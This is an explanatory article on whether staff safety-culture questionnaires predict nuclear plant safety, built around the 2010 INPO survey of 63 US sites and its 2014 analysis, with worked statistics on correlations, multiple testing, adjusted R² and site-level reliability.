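# Do nuclear safety culture surveys predict plant safety?

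## Safety culture surveys, plant performance measures and what prediction means

Safety culture is the set of shared beliefs, values and habits that determines how much weight an organisation gives safety against other goals, such as output and cost. Companies that run nuclear power plants try to measure it with staff questionnaires, and they treat a low or falling average score as an early sign of trouble. The question is whether plants with low scores go on to have more emergency shutdowns, more problems found on inspection and more complaints from workers than plants with high scores.

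### Where the idea came from

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel that reports to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, introduced the term "safety culture" after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. The group traced the accident to "the so-called human element" and concluded that formal procedures needed a "nuclear safety culture" to supplement them. American investigators had likewise blamed management more than hardware for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. In 1991 the advisory group defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which establish that safety issues get the attention their significance warrants. J.N. Sorensen reviewed this history in 2002 for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Sorensen's report, *Safety Culture*, said the group had drawn up 143 questions for judging a culture but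 had never shown that a good culture goes with safe operation, a relationship that was "simply assumed".

The US regulator and the nuclear industry began assessing safety culture before anyone had proved that such assessments predict plant safety. The discovery in 2002 of damage to the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio led the regulator to look harder for cultural weaknesses, and its inspectors have had procedures for assessing them since 2006, according to the NRC's *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors*. The industry's own body for evaluating plants is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities set up after Three Mile Island. INPO's *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012) argues that problems had crept in over time before each of the well-known accidents, and that recognising them could have prevented the accident or made it less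 severe. INPO therefore wants plant leaders to measure the health of their culture often and to watch the trend more than the absolute value. A questionnaire is an obvious tool for this because managers can use it before anything has gone wrong at a plant.

### Inside a questionnaire

INPO's 2010 survey of staff at 63 American nuclear sites is a good example of a safety culture survey. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) includes a sample of the survey's statements, such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals", "My supervisor is usually available when I have a question or problem", and "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns." Staff rated each statement on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", where 5 means "somewhat agree" and 6 means "agree",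 or ticked "do not know". The final version had 60 statements in nine groups, including management commitment to safety, willingness to raise concerns, and questioning attitude (the habit of challenging assumptions and reporting anything odd).

A worker who ticks "agree" for half the statements and "somewhat agree" for the rest has an average of 5.5. The site score is the average over everyone sampled at that site. Analysts use a measure called the intraclass correlation to check whether a few dozen people can represent a whole site.

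The first sample statement is about the station, the second is about one manager, and the third is about the respondent. A respondent could strongly agree with the third even at a badly run plant.

Questionnaires measure safety climate, which is what staff say they perceive about safety at a given time. Morrow and colleagues follow the organisational theorist Edgar Schein in defining culture as the basic assumptions that a group learned while solving its problems and now teaches to newcomers as the correct way to perceive and think. People seldom notice assumptions that everyone around them holds. For example, a control room crew that has treated a certain alarm as a nuisance for years might sincerely agree that staff at their plant report problems promptly. Many studies, including that of Morrow and colleagues, still call the questionnaire result "culture". The difference matters when a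 score is only weakly related to events, because the culture may have little effect or the questionnaire may not have measured it.

### What plants and regulators count

Nuclear accidents are too rare to compare with survey scores, so researchers use less serious events that happen often enough to count. Morrow and colleagues used eleven measures, seven from the NRC and four from INPO. The table groups them by type.

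| Measure | What it records | Who keeps it | Why it is only a stand-in for accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams | Immediate reactor shutdowns that nobody scheduled | Plants report them, the NRC checks | A scram is also a protective action that worked |
| Inspection findings | Deficiencies in a plant's performance that NRC inspectors document | NRC | The count depends on inspection effort and rules |
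| Cross-cutting aspects | Labels on findings that name an underlying cause, such as poor decision-making | NRC | The label is an inspector's judgement |
| Action matrix column | How closely the NRC supervises the plant, from 1 to 5 | NRC | Most plants are in column 1 |
| Allegations | Safety concerns reported to the NRC, whose truth nobody has yet established | NRC | A low count can mean contentment or fear |
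| Forced loss rate | Percentage of expected output lost to unplanned events | INPO | Lost output is often a commercial problem only |
| Chemistry index | Impurities and corrosion products in plant systems, relative to set limits | INPO | It reflects upkeep, at some distance from accidents |
| Human error rate | Harmful events per month that result from human error | INPO | Someone has to recognise the error as the cause |
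| Injury rate | Accidents that cause death or lost or restricted working days, per 200,000 hours worked | INPO | Falls and cuts have little to do with the reactor |

Scrams are the most concrete of these measures. The NRC reports them per 7,000 hours in which the reactor is critical (sustaining a chain reaction), or about 80% of a year. A reactor that ran for 8,000 hours and scrammed twice would have a rate of 1.75. The NRC tracks scrams because they upset the plant's stability and put demands on critical safety functions (*Voluntary Reporting of Performance Indicators*, 2007). Plants submit their figures every quarter and inspectors verify them (*PI Summary*). The NRC acknowledges that such indicators don't cover all of a plant's performance, and it sends inspectors to examine the rest.

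The NRC issues an inspection finding when it judges a deficiency to be more than minor, and grades the finding by colour for safety significance: Green for very low, White for low, Yellow for moderate and Red for high. The NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), an August 2026 inspection report on a Michigan plant, contains two Green findings. In the first, the owner had failed to carry out its radiation protection programme during work with high alpha contamination. In the second, it had failed to assess the internal radiation dose of people in areas with elevated airborne radioactivity. The inspectors attributed the first to "problem identification and resolution" and the second to "human performance". These are two of the NRC's three cross-cutting areas, so called because weaknesses in them can show up anywhere in a plant. The third is the freedom of staff to raise concerns.

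In 2010 inspectors also labelled the finding with a specific aspect within the area. If four or more findings in twelve months had the same aspect, and the NRC doubted that the plant was dealing with it, the plant received a formal notice of concern called a "substantive cross-cutting issue". Morrow and colleagues use the number of these notices as one of their eleven measures. They also count all findings with an aspect, those in human performance, and those in problem identification and resolution. In both years of data, the averages for the two areas add up exactly to the average for the total, so the eleven measures provide fewer than eleven separate tests.

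Findings also depend on the rules in force at the time. In May 2026 the NRC stopped assigning aspects and now labels findings by area only, according to its *Change Notice 26-022* (2026). New screening rules took effect the same month, under which some deficiencies will never become reported findings, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC is also cutting its routine inspection hours by 38%, according to its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). A plant could therefore have fewer findings in 2027 than in 2025 without having changed. These changes have less effect on comparisons between plants in the same year, provided inspectors apply the rules evenly.

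The NRC uses the action matrix to turn graded findings and indicators into a level of supervision. Under its current rules, set out in *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), a plant with only Green results sits in column 1. White results generally move it to column 2, one Yellow to column 3, and several Yellows or one Red to column 4. Column 5 means unacceptable performance. The scale is coarse, and most plants are at one end of it. For 2025 the NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in the best category and the other five in the next, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The NRC also expects a plant in column 4 to commission an outside assessment of its safety culture, which complicates research on culture because poor performance can itself prompt an assessment.

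Allegations are the hardest measure to interpret. Any member of the public can make one, though researchers usually want those from people who work at the plant. Morrow and colleagues suggest that a sharp rise may mean staff have lost confidence in the plant's own system for fixing problems or no longer feel safe using it. But the counts are small and can vary widely from year to year. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* (2026) lists 4 from onsite sources at the Saint Lucie plant in 2023, 21 in 2024 and 3 in 2025. At Palisades the count went from 1 in 2022 to 8 in 2025 and 12 in the first nine months of 2026, while the owner was preparing the closed plant to run again. A restart brings new work and new people, which could raise the count even if the climate were not getting worse.

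### Correlation, reliability and validity

The usual way to compare site scores with any of these measures is a correlation, written r. It runs from -1 to 1 and expresses how closely two measures move together. If high scores go with few scrams, r is negative, which in this field is the hoped-for result. Here are five invented sites:

| Site | Site score | Scrams in the survey year | Scrams in the following year |
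|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 5.4 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 5.6 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 5.8 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |

The average score is 5.6 and the average number of scrams is 1 in both years. The numerator of r is each site's difference from the average score multiplied by its difference from the average number of scrams, summed across sites. For the following year this sum is -0.4. The denominator reflects how widely scores and scrams each vary. It is the square root of the product of their summed squared differences, here √(0.40 × 4), or 1.26. Dividing -0.4 by 1.26 gives an r of -0.32.

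A correlation of -0.32 means that the two measures share about 10% of their variance (the square of r). Predicting each site's scrams from its score with the best straight line would reduce the squared error by a tenth compared with guessing the average every time, and the typical error by only about 5%.

For the survey year, the same calculation gives a correlation of -0.47, or 22% of the variance. The two columns differ only by one scram, which has moved from site A to site B. Real studies have more sites, but they also count few events per site.

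Reliability is the degree to which a measurement would come out the same if repeated under the same conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Low reliability weakens the observed correlation between two measures, which roughly equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For example, if the true correlation between culture and scrams is -0.50, the site scores have a reliability of 0.70, and one year's scram count, which depends a good deal on luck, has a reliability of 0.50, the observed correlation will be about -0.30. A modest observed correlation can therefore reflect a stronger true one. High reliability doesn't show that a questionnaire measures safety culture, because it could be consistently measuring something else.

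Validity concerns whether a score is related to what it is supposed to indicate. A score has concurrent validity if it is related to outcomes in the same period, and predictive validity if it is related to later ones. Staff answered the survey between June and August 2010, and Morrow and colleagues tested both kinds of validity by comparing the scores with plant data for 2010 and for 2011. Some of the 2010 data predates the survey, so some respondents already knew about scrams from earlier that year when they answered.

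### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Safety culture predicts safety" can mean that survey scores correlate with plant performance, that they forecast it, or that a better culture causes better performance. Each claim requires different evidence.

For the claim that scores go with performance, a correlation is enough, and it hardly matters which year the data come from.

A survey score can have predictive validity in the textbook sense, because it correlates with next year's events, and still be useless as a warning if it adds no information to the plant's record. This can happen because troubled plants tend to stay troubled. In the invented example, scrams in the survey year correlate at 0.75 with scrams in the following year, far more closely than the site scores do. Once an analyst controls for the earlier scrams, the scores add practically nothing; the remaining correlation is 0.07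 and has the wrong sign.

The claim that culture affects safety is the one that would justify spending money on changing a culture. Morrow and colleagues offer a reasonable theory of how this could happen, in which culture shapes what workers think is acceptable, workers who think shortcuts are acceptable take them, and each shortcut weakens the plant's defences until they fail to stop an event. But the same correlation would appear if a run of scrams led staff to answer the survey more negatively (reverse causation), or if something else, such as a shortage of money, harmed both the equipment and morale.

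An operator who uses site scores as an early warning relies on them to forecast later plant performance. The scores could do this even if safety culture did not affect performance, much as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. Morrow and colleagues could test for association and, with a single year of follow-up, to a limited extent for forecasting. They stated explicitly that they could not draw a conclusion about cause from one round of a survey and a set of correlations.

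## The 2010 survey of 63 US nuclear sites

The first aim of the survey that Morrow and colleagues analysed was to check a list of safety culture traits. In February 2010 a panel of 16 people from industries that the NRC regulates, including reactor operators, medical facilities and users of industrial gauges, agreed on eight traits of a good safety culture, which the NRC was preparing to put into a policy statement. Small groups of experts had written most earlier lists of this kind. Ken Koves, a psychologist at INPO, wanted to find out whether the answers of thousands of plant workers would fall into groups similar to the eight traits. The second aim was to find out whether those answers were related to how the plants performed.

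### Who paid, who ran it and who checked it

In November 2010, Koves and the NRC's Valerie Barnes, two of the paper's three authors, described how the survey was organised to a committee of outside experts that advises the agency. According to the transcript (the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Reliability and PRA Subcommittee*, 2010), the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, sponsored the survey and paid the vendor that ran it. INPO developed the questionnaire and did most of the analysis. NRC staff reviewed the questionnaire, suggested extra statements and commented on the design. The NRC also hired Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, to verify INPO's analyses and run some more with the NRC's own data.

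Both organisations were nervous about data on individual plants. The laboratory therefore worked at INPO with the site names masked, so that neither side could match the other's figures to a particular plant.

So the industry paid for and largely carried out a test of its own questionnaire. The NRC also had a stake, because it wanted the results in time for its policy statement. Idaho's check makes a plain error in the calculations less likely, but it doesn't address why the authors reported only some outcomes. The masking also makes it hard for outsiders to see which plants produce a given correlation.

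Koves presented the first results on 16 September, five weeks after the last answers came in, and the discussion touched on the strength of the correlations, according to the NRC's *Public Meeting with External Panelists on Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2010). In November, when the plant data for 2011 did not yet exist, Barnes told the committee that the team was not predicting how plants would perform the next year. The comparison with 2011 came in the 2014 paper.

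### The questionnaire and the sample

Koves started from a 73-statement survey that a group of utilities already used and that followed INPO's published principles. He edited most of the statements and added some on communication. NRC staff then added others from research on hospitals, construction sites, offshore oil platforms and chemical plants. The final survey had 110 statements, which is very long. Koves told the committee that the length was deliberate, because he did not want anyone to accuse the team of leaving something out.

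Each site supplied a list of its employees and long-term contractors, and the vendor drew about 100 names at random from each list. It invited 6,333 people by email and collected answers online from 14 June to 11 August 2010, sending reminders until at least 30 people at a site had replied. Of those invited, 3,031 (48%) responded, and 2,876 answered enough of the statements to be included in the analysis, an average of 46 per site. The survey covered 63 of the country's 65 operating sites (97%). One of the missing sites was busy with another survey, and the organisers left out the other by mistake.

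Random selection was a strength, because managers could not choose who spoke for their plant. The 48% response rate was a weaker point. The committee's chairman, Dennis Bley, worried about self-selection, meaning that people who reply may differ from those who don't. If disillusioned workers were equally likely to ignore the email at every site, all the scores would be too high by a similar amount and the correlations would hardly change. The correlations would change if the pattern differed between sites, and Koves acknowledged that some plants had promoted the survey much more than others. He replied that INPO's other surveys, which had far higher response rates but covered fewer plants, had given very similar correlations. Barnes added that this response rate was adequate for research across an industry, but that anyone judging the culture of a single organisation would need to be surer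 of it.

Bley also objected that nearly everyone who answered had already seen INPO's principles, so they knew what a good plant was supposed to look like. Koves doubted that people had memorised the sixty or so detailed attributes under the principles, and Barnes pointed to the statements from other industries. Neither reply fully answers the objection, because a worker can see that "agree" is the approved response to "Decision-making at this site reflects a conservative approach to nuclear safety" without having memorised anything. Koves also told the committee that he saw little value in negatively worded statements, which some survey designers include to catch people who agree with everything.

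### From 110 statements to nine factors

The researchers split the respondents at random into two halves. They ran a principal components analysis on the first half, which finds groups of statements, called factors, that people tend to answer alike. For example, if workers who rate their supervisor as more available also rate the supervisor's coaching more highly, the two statements go into the same factor. The researchers have to name each factor themselves, based on the statements in it.

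Nine groups of statements made sense to the researchers, and together these accounted for 58% of the variation in the answers. The researchers then cut 50 statements because many people had skipped them or ticked "do not know", they had little in common with the rest, or they repeated one another. None of these reasons involves plant performance, so the cut could not have biased the survey towards the outcomes. They checked the 60-statement version on the other half of the respondents and judged the fit adequate. One of their fit statistics, the comparative fit index, was 0.88, slightly below the 0.90 that researchers often treat as the minimum.

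The table lists the nine factors. Each factor has 22 correlations (eleven outcomes in each of two years), and the last column shows how many of them the paper marks as statistically significant.

| Factor | Statements | Mean (1 to 7) | Correlation with overall score | Significant correlations, of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management commitment to safety | 20 | 5.07 | 0.98 | 13 |
| Willingness to raise concerns | 6 | 5.81 | 0.87 | 6 |
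| Decision-making | 5 | 5.98 | 0.96 | 15 |
| Supervisor responsibility | 6 | 5.63 | 0.86 | 10 |
| Questioning attitude | 6 | 5.93 | 0.87 | 14 |
| Safety communication | 7 | 5.78 | 0.95 | 9 |
| Personal responsibility | 3 | 6.54 | 0.37 | 4 |
| Prioritising safety | 4 | 5.98 | 0.90 | 7 |
| Training quality | 3 | 5.75 | 0.80 | 6 |

Except for personal responsibility, these factors rank the sites in almost the same order. A plant whose workers think well of its managers also scores well on decisions, communication and priorities. Some of the overlap comes from how the overall score is calculated, since management commitment supplies a third of its statements, but decision-making supplies only five and still correlates with the overall score at 0.96. Barnes compared this with intelligence testing, where verbal and mathematical scores are distinguishable but share a large general component. The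 general component in the survey could be safety culture or how people feel about their employer, and the grouping of the answers cannot show which.

AREVA, a supplier of nuclear fuel, gave a slightly altered version of the survey to its fuel staff, and 673 of about 993 people completed it. A management factor again came out first, though Koves found the factors less distinct and harder to name. This survey could only check the factors, because correlations would have required more than one organisation.

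### The overall score against eleven outcomes

The researchers first checked that colleagues at each site agreed enough to justify averaging their answers, then correlated the 63 site scores with the eleven outcome measures. For all eleven, a negative correlation means that sites with higher scores tended to have better outcomes. An asterisk marks a correlation with a p-value below 0.05, which means that if the score and the outcome were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least that large less than 5% of the time. The 95% intervals are not in the paper and were calculated from each correlation and the number of sites.

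| Outcome | 2010 | 95% interval | 2011 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams | -0.37* | -0.57 to -0.13 | -0.27* | -0.49 to -0.02 |
| Allegations | -0.21 | -0.44 to 0.04 | -0.36* | -0.56 to -0.12 |
| All findings with a cross-cutting aspect | -0.39* | -0.58 to -0.16 | -0.20 | -0.43 to 0.05 |
| Findings in human performance | -0.28* | -0.49 to -0.03 | -0.12 | -0.36 to 0.13 |
| Findings in problem identification and resolution | -0.37* | -0.57 to -0.13 | -0.27* | -0.49 to -0.02 |
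| Substantive cross-cutting issues | -0.23 | -0.45 to 0.02 | -0.26* | -0.48 to -0.01 |
| Action matrix column | -0.23 | -0.45 to 0.02 | -0.30* | -0.51 to -0.06 |
| Chemistry index | -0.27* | -0.49 to -0.02 | -0.45* | -0.63 to -0.23 |
| Human error rate | -0.36* | -0.56 to -0.12 | -0.22 | -0.44 to 0.03 |
| Forced loss rate | -0.11 | -0.35 to 0.14 | -0.31* | -0.52 to -0.07 |
| Injury rate | 0.01 | -0.24 to 0.26 | -0.25 | -0.47 to 0.00 |

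Six of the eleven correlations are significant in 2010 and seven in 2011. Those for scrams, problem identification findings and the chemistry index are significant in both years. Sites with more than two scrams in 2010 generally scored below the average of 5.61.

The paper contains a few errors. The text gives the correlation with all cross-cutting aspects as -0.41, but the results table gives -0.39. The text also reports that no factor was related to the human error rate in 2011, but the table marks two that were. The mean and standard deviation given for scrams in 2011 (0.24 and 0.67) are the same as those given for substantive cross-cutting issues that year, while the paper's regression results imply a standard deviation of about 0.98 for scrams. Someone probably copied the wrong numbers into the text, and the correlation for scrams is probably sound.

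The researchers had expected correlations of 0.20 to 0.30 in size, and their results are in line with three reviews that pooled studies from other industries and found averages between 0.22 and 0.39. The agreement is looser than these numbers imply, because two of the reviews, and much of the research behind all three, concern injuries and accidents to workers. The nuclear survey did worst on injury rate, with a correlation of zero in 2010 and an uncertain -0.25 in 2011. The researchers suggest that slips and falls have less to do with a plant's culture than its other measures do, which may well be right.

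### Sixty-three sites

Nearly 3,000 people answered, but for the purpose of the correlations the sample is 63. That is a small number, and the intervals in the table show how small. The calculation uses the Fisher transformation, which converts r into a quantity z whose margin of error depends only on the number of sites:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

The 2010 correlation with scrams was -0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.57 to -0.13. To calculate the interval, the correlation is converted to a z of -0.388. The standard error for 63 sites is 1/√60, or 0.129, so adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range from -0.641 to -0.135, which is then converted back to correlations. Across this interval, the variance the score shares with scrams runs from less than 2% to about a third. A manager would use the survey very differently at these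 two extremes, and the data are consistent with both.

Even these intervals are somewhat too narrow. The formula assumes roughly normally distributed measurements from independent sites, but scrams and allegations are skewed counts that a few plants can dominate, and several sites often belong to the same operator.

The paper states that safety culture accounts for 7 to 21% of the variance in most of its measures. This range comes from squaring only the significant correlations. With 63 sites, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant, so leaving out the rest removes every value below about 6% and makes the relationship look stronger. The average of all 22 squared correlations is 8%.

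### Twenty-two tests

Morrow and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests they ran. With 22 tests at the 0.05 level, we should expect about one false positive even if the survey measures nothing useful. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to 0.0023. With 63 sites, a correlation must then be about 0.38 or larger in magnitude to pass. Two of the thirteen significant correlations do: all cross-cutting aspects in 2010 (-0.39) and the chemistry index in 2011 (-0.45). Scrams and problem identification findings in 2010, both at -0.37, just miss.

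Only one of the two remaining results concerns a later year, and it is about impurities in plant systems, so they are weak evidence that a survey predicts accidents.

Eleven of the thirteen results fail the Bonferroni correction, but that does not show they are due to chance. The correction guards against even one false positive, and it is stricter than necessary when outcomes overlap as much as these do. The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which tolerates a small share of false positives among the results it accepts, keeps seven or eight. In addition, 21 of the 22 correlations have the expected sign. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the measures were independent, because errors in overlapping measures tend to go in the same direction, but chance alone is still a poor explanation for the table as a whole.

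A simpler explanation fits better: the true correlation was about -0.25 for every measure in both years. A study of 63 sites would then detect each correlation only about half the time, giving around 11 significant results out of 22, scattered more or less at random. The actual number was 13. The 22 correlations also vary no more than expected from sampling error. Their standard deviation is 0.10, and chance alone would produce about 0.12 for separate measures of this kind. The study therefore supports a modest general association between site scores and plant performance, but provides little evidence about which measures the survey predicts well.

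One weakness of the count of 22 is that nobody outside the project knows how many comparisons the team made. In 2010, Koves showed the committee a table of correlations that included automatic scrams, the availability of emergency power and an index of personnel safety, and he remarked that "we looked at a lot more than this". None of those three measures is among the outcomes in the 2014 paper. The authors explain there that they chose INPO measures that were distinct from the NRC's and plausibly connected with culture. That rule is sensible, but nobody had published it before the first results were in.

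INPO runs a separate staff survey before each of its plant evaluations. Koves said that some years earlier, INPO analysts had looked for correlations between that survey and plant performance and found none, which he attributed to how they had analysed the data. A committee member, Mario Bonaca, recalled similar studies from years before, in which even a plant with a bad reputation had not shown the expected pattern. These recollections came without numbers and can't refute a study with a published table, but they do suggest that the published result is more favourable than the average of all such attempts.

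### The same year and the next

Morrow and colleagues conclude that the relationships were more consistent, and tended to be stronger, when they measured performance in the same year as the survey. This pattern is hard to see in the overall survey score. Its eleven correlations with performance average 0.26 in 2010 and 0.27 in 2011, ignoring signs. Five are stronger in 2010 and six in 2011.

On these figures, the correlation was still present a year later, which is encouraging for anyone who wants an early warning, but the authors did not adjust for the plants' earlier records.

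They also note that the score was significantly related to the action matrix in 2011 but not in 2010, and suggest that low scores may reflect problems that are "starting to add up" and draw a response from the NRC only later. This explanation is reasonable, but the change between the years is weak evidence for it. The correlation moved from -0.23, just short of the significance threshold, to -0.30, just past it, and the two intervals almost coincide.

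### Questioning attitude and personal responsibility

Of the nine factors, questioning attitude has the most notable correlations. It covers whether people at the plant notice problems and act on them, with statements such as "Personnel promptly identify and report conditions that can affect nuclear safety". Sites that scored lower on it tended to have more allegations in 2010 (-0.41) and 2011 (-0.48), and more findings with a cross-cutting aspect in 2010 (-0.47). Unlike the overall score, it was also related to injuries in 2011 (-0.33).

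The paper reports 198 correlations, covering nine factors, eleven outcomes and two years, and marks 84 as significant. Chance alone would produce about ten. A Bonferroni correction for all 198 raises the size of correlation needed for significance to roughly 0.45, and questioning attitude still exceeds that with allegations in 2011 and with cross-cutting aspects in 2010. A different vendor's survey from a couple of years earlier also supports the finding. Koves told the committee that the factor in that survey that correlated best with other measures described a passive culture, which is close to the opposite of a questioning attitude.

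The connection with allegations is plausible, since workers who trust their plant to deal with problems have little reason to go to the NRC. Questioning attitude is therefore a good candidate for a new test, though -0.48 is not a reliable estimate because the largest of many correlations is usually inflated by chance.

In 2010, sites where staff rated the training highly tended to have fewer scrams. The correlation was -0.46, the strongest that any factor had with scrams, and the paper highlighted it. In 2011 the correlation was -0.09.

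Personal responsibility did worst, with only four of its 22 correlations significant and several of the rest zero or slightly positive. Its three statements are about the respondent, not the plant, and the average answer was 6.54 out of 7. When almost everyone strongly agrees, there is little variation to correlate with anything else. The paper suggests that people rate their own attitudes more kindly than those of colleagues or the organisation, and that the factor may not be a useful indicator of culture. In a questionnaire, it is therefore more useful to ask people what happens around them than whether they personally care about safety, which produces the same answer nearly everywhere.

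### The claim of 23 to 52%

The largest numbers in the paper come from a follow-up analysis. For each outcome, the authors put all nine factors into one regression, which finds the weighted combination that best fits the data. They report that the factors "collectively accounted for 23–52% of the variance" in same-year performance. They name forced loss rate as the only exception, but the injury rate, at 15%, is also outside the range. The 52% figure is misleading.

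A regression can always use extra predictors to fit accidents of the data. With k predictors that have no real connection to the outcome, the expected share of variance explained, R², is k/(n − 1). For nine predictors and 63 sites that is 9/62, or 0.145. Nine columns of random numbers would therefore "explain" about 15% of the variance in scrams. Adjusted R² corrects for this:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1)/(n − k − 1)

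The adjusted value averages zero when the predictors are unrelated to the outcome, and can be slightly negative. The authors report the adjusted values in their tables but quote the unadjusted ones in the text.

| Outcome | 2010 R² | 2010 adjusted | 2011 R² | 2011 adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Allegations | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| All cross-cutting aspects | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.10 | -0.06 |
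| Human performance findings | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.08 | -0.07 |
| Problem identification findings | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Substantive cross-cutting issues | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Action matrix column | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Chemistry index | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Human error rate | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.13 | -0.02 |
| Forced loss rate | 0.09 | -0.07 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Injury rate | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

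For 2011, seven of the eleven adjusted values lie between -0.07 and 0.06, and only the regressions for allegations and the chemistry index are significant. For scrams in 2010, the nine factors explain 12% after adjustment, the same as the overall score alone. In these regressions, at least, the adjusted values do show the decline the authors describe, averaging 0.16 in 2010 and 0.06 in 2011. The nine-factor version fitted the results for 2010, when people answered the survey, but mostly failed to fit those for 2011, which is typical of a model with too many variables for its data.

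Allegations are the exception, with adjusted values of 0.43 and 0.39 that are far too high to be chance, although a single site with 66 allegations in 2010, eleven times the average, may account for much of the first value. Yet the individual weights in these regressions make little sense. Each weight is supposed to give the effect, in standard deviations, of one factor when the other eight stay the same. The weight for questioning attitude and allegations in 2010 is -1.11, which would mean that a site one standard deviation higher on questioning attitude had nine fewer allegations a year, when the average site had six. The weights for prioritising safety are positive in both years, 0.48 and 0.53, which would mean that putting safety before production led workers to complain more to the regulator. On its own, prioritising safety has a weak negative correlation with allegations.

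The regressions produce weights above 1 and reversed signs because the factors overlap, which is a common problem. Management commitment and decision-making correlate at 0.93 across sites, so a regression can separate their effects only by relying on the few sites where they diverge. This correlation alone multiplies the margin of error on each of their weights by at least 2.7. The regressions therefore cannot show which part of a culture matters. Their only solid result is that the survey as a whole contains more information about allegations than its overall average does.

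### The authors' limits and the missing repeat

Morrow and colleagues call their findings exploratory and describe the data as snapshots of both culture and performance. They accept that the relationship between the two is "highly dependent on how and when" researchers measure each. They propose no score for separating healthy plants from unhealthy ones, and they point out that no established threshold exists. They add that a survey is not a full assessment of a culture, and they do not know whether the results would apply to other industries. They write that researchers would need several rounds of the survey and several years of plant data to establish that culture consistently predicts safety.

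Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019), from Oak Ridge Associated Universities, cite the paper less carefully, as part of their evidence that safety performance improves as safety culture does. The survey measured each site only once, so it compared high-scoring plants with low-scoring ones and could not show whether a plant's safety performance changes when its culture does.

The authors asked for further rounds, but neither INPO nor the NRC has released a second survey that tests site scores against later plant performance. The NRC's *Independent Evaluation of INPO's Nuclear Safety Culture Survey and Construct Validation Study* (2012) covers the same 2010 survey. Outsiders cannot easily run such a test because the survey data belong to INPO, which shared them with the NRC under a 2007 agreement, and the paper doesn't list the scores of individual sites. The case that safety culture surveys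 are related to performance across the US nuclear industry therefore still depends on one survey, which 2,876 people answered in one summer.

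## Turning individual answers into a plant score

Morrow and colleagues surveyed individuals, but scrams and inspection findings are recorded for whole plants, so they averaged the answers at each site before comparing them with those measures. The average describes the plant only if respondents had the same thing in mind, answers from the same plant are more alike than answers from different plants, and the people who answered resemble those who did not.

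People who answer the same survey question may be rating different things. When the US Department of Energy (2020) asked staff at organisations it was assessing what safety culture meant to them, the great majority talked about worker safety. Someone thinking of falls and someone thinking of the reactor could both tick "agree" to the same statement. In *Development of a Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI)*, the British researchers Siegl, Clarke and colleagues found a similar problem with the word "leadership". They asked 14 nuclear workers to think aloud while filling in a draft survey, and the workers consistently said their answers depended on which level of leadership they had in mind. The researchers therefore split the statements into separate ones about line managers and senior leaders. In the second of two later surveys, 3,480 staff gave their line managers an average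 of 4.12 out of 5 and their senior leaders 3.77.

Analysts use two kinds of statistic, agreement and reliability, to justify averaging workers' answers into a plant score. *Answers to 20 questions about interrater reliability and interrater agreement* (2008) is a tutorial on both. *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners* (O'Neill, 2017) describes agreement as consensus. Agreement is high when everyone at a plant gives about the same answer, and reliability is high when the averages separate one plant from another. If every nuclear worker in the country ticked 6, agreement would be perfect and reliability would be zero. A survey meant to show which plants will have more scrams needs reliability.

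### How much sites differ

The usual measures of reliability here are two intraclass correlations. ICC(1) is the share of the variation in individual answers that lies between sites, and ICC(2) is the reliability of the site averages. Both come from a statistic called F, which compares the actual spread of the site averages with the spread that would arise if the respondents had been dealt out to sites at random. With k people per site, the formulas are:

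ICC(1) = (F − 1) / (F + k − 1)

ICC(2) = (F − 1) / F

Morrow and colleagues print the F values but not the ICCs, so the ICCs here are calculations from F and the average of 46 respondents per site. For the overall score, F is 3.71:

ICC(1) = 2.71 / 48.71 = 0.056

ICC(2) = 2.71 / 3.71 = 0.73

The variance of the site averages is 3.71 times what chance alone would produce. About 27% of it (1/3.71) is therefore noise, and the other 73% reflects real differences between sites.

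The ICC(1) of 0.056 means that about 94% of the variation is among people who work at the same site. Some of this is noise, such as mood or a misread statement, but some reflects real differences in experience, because a security guard and a reactor operator see different parts of the plant. A typical ICC(1) in research on organisational climate is about 0.12. A lower figure is unsurprising for nuclear plants because they all work to the same INPO principles and NRC rules.

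The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.79 for the overall score without specifying whether this is the spread of individuals or of site averages. It must be individuals, because site averages that far apart, with an F of 3.71, would require more disagreement within sites than a seven-point scale allows. The true site scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.056 × 0.79²), or about 0.19. Roughly two-thirds of American nuclear sites would have a true score between 5.4 and 5.8, a range that lies between "somewhat agree" and "agree".

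If the answers are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen worker from a plant at the top of that range has only about a 63% chance of giving a higher rating than a randomly chosen worker from a plant at the bottom.

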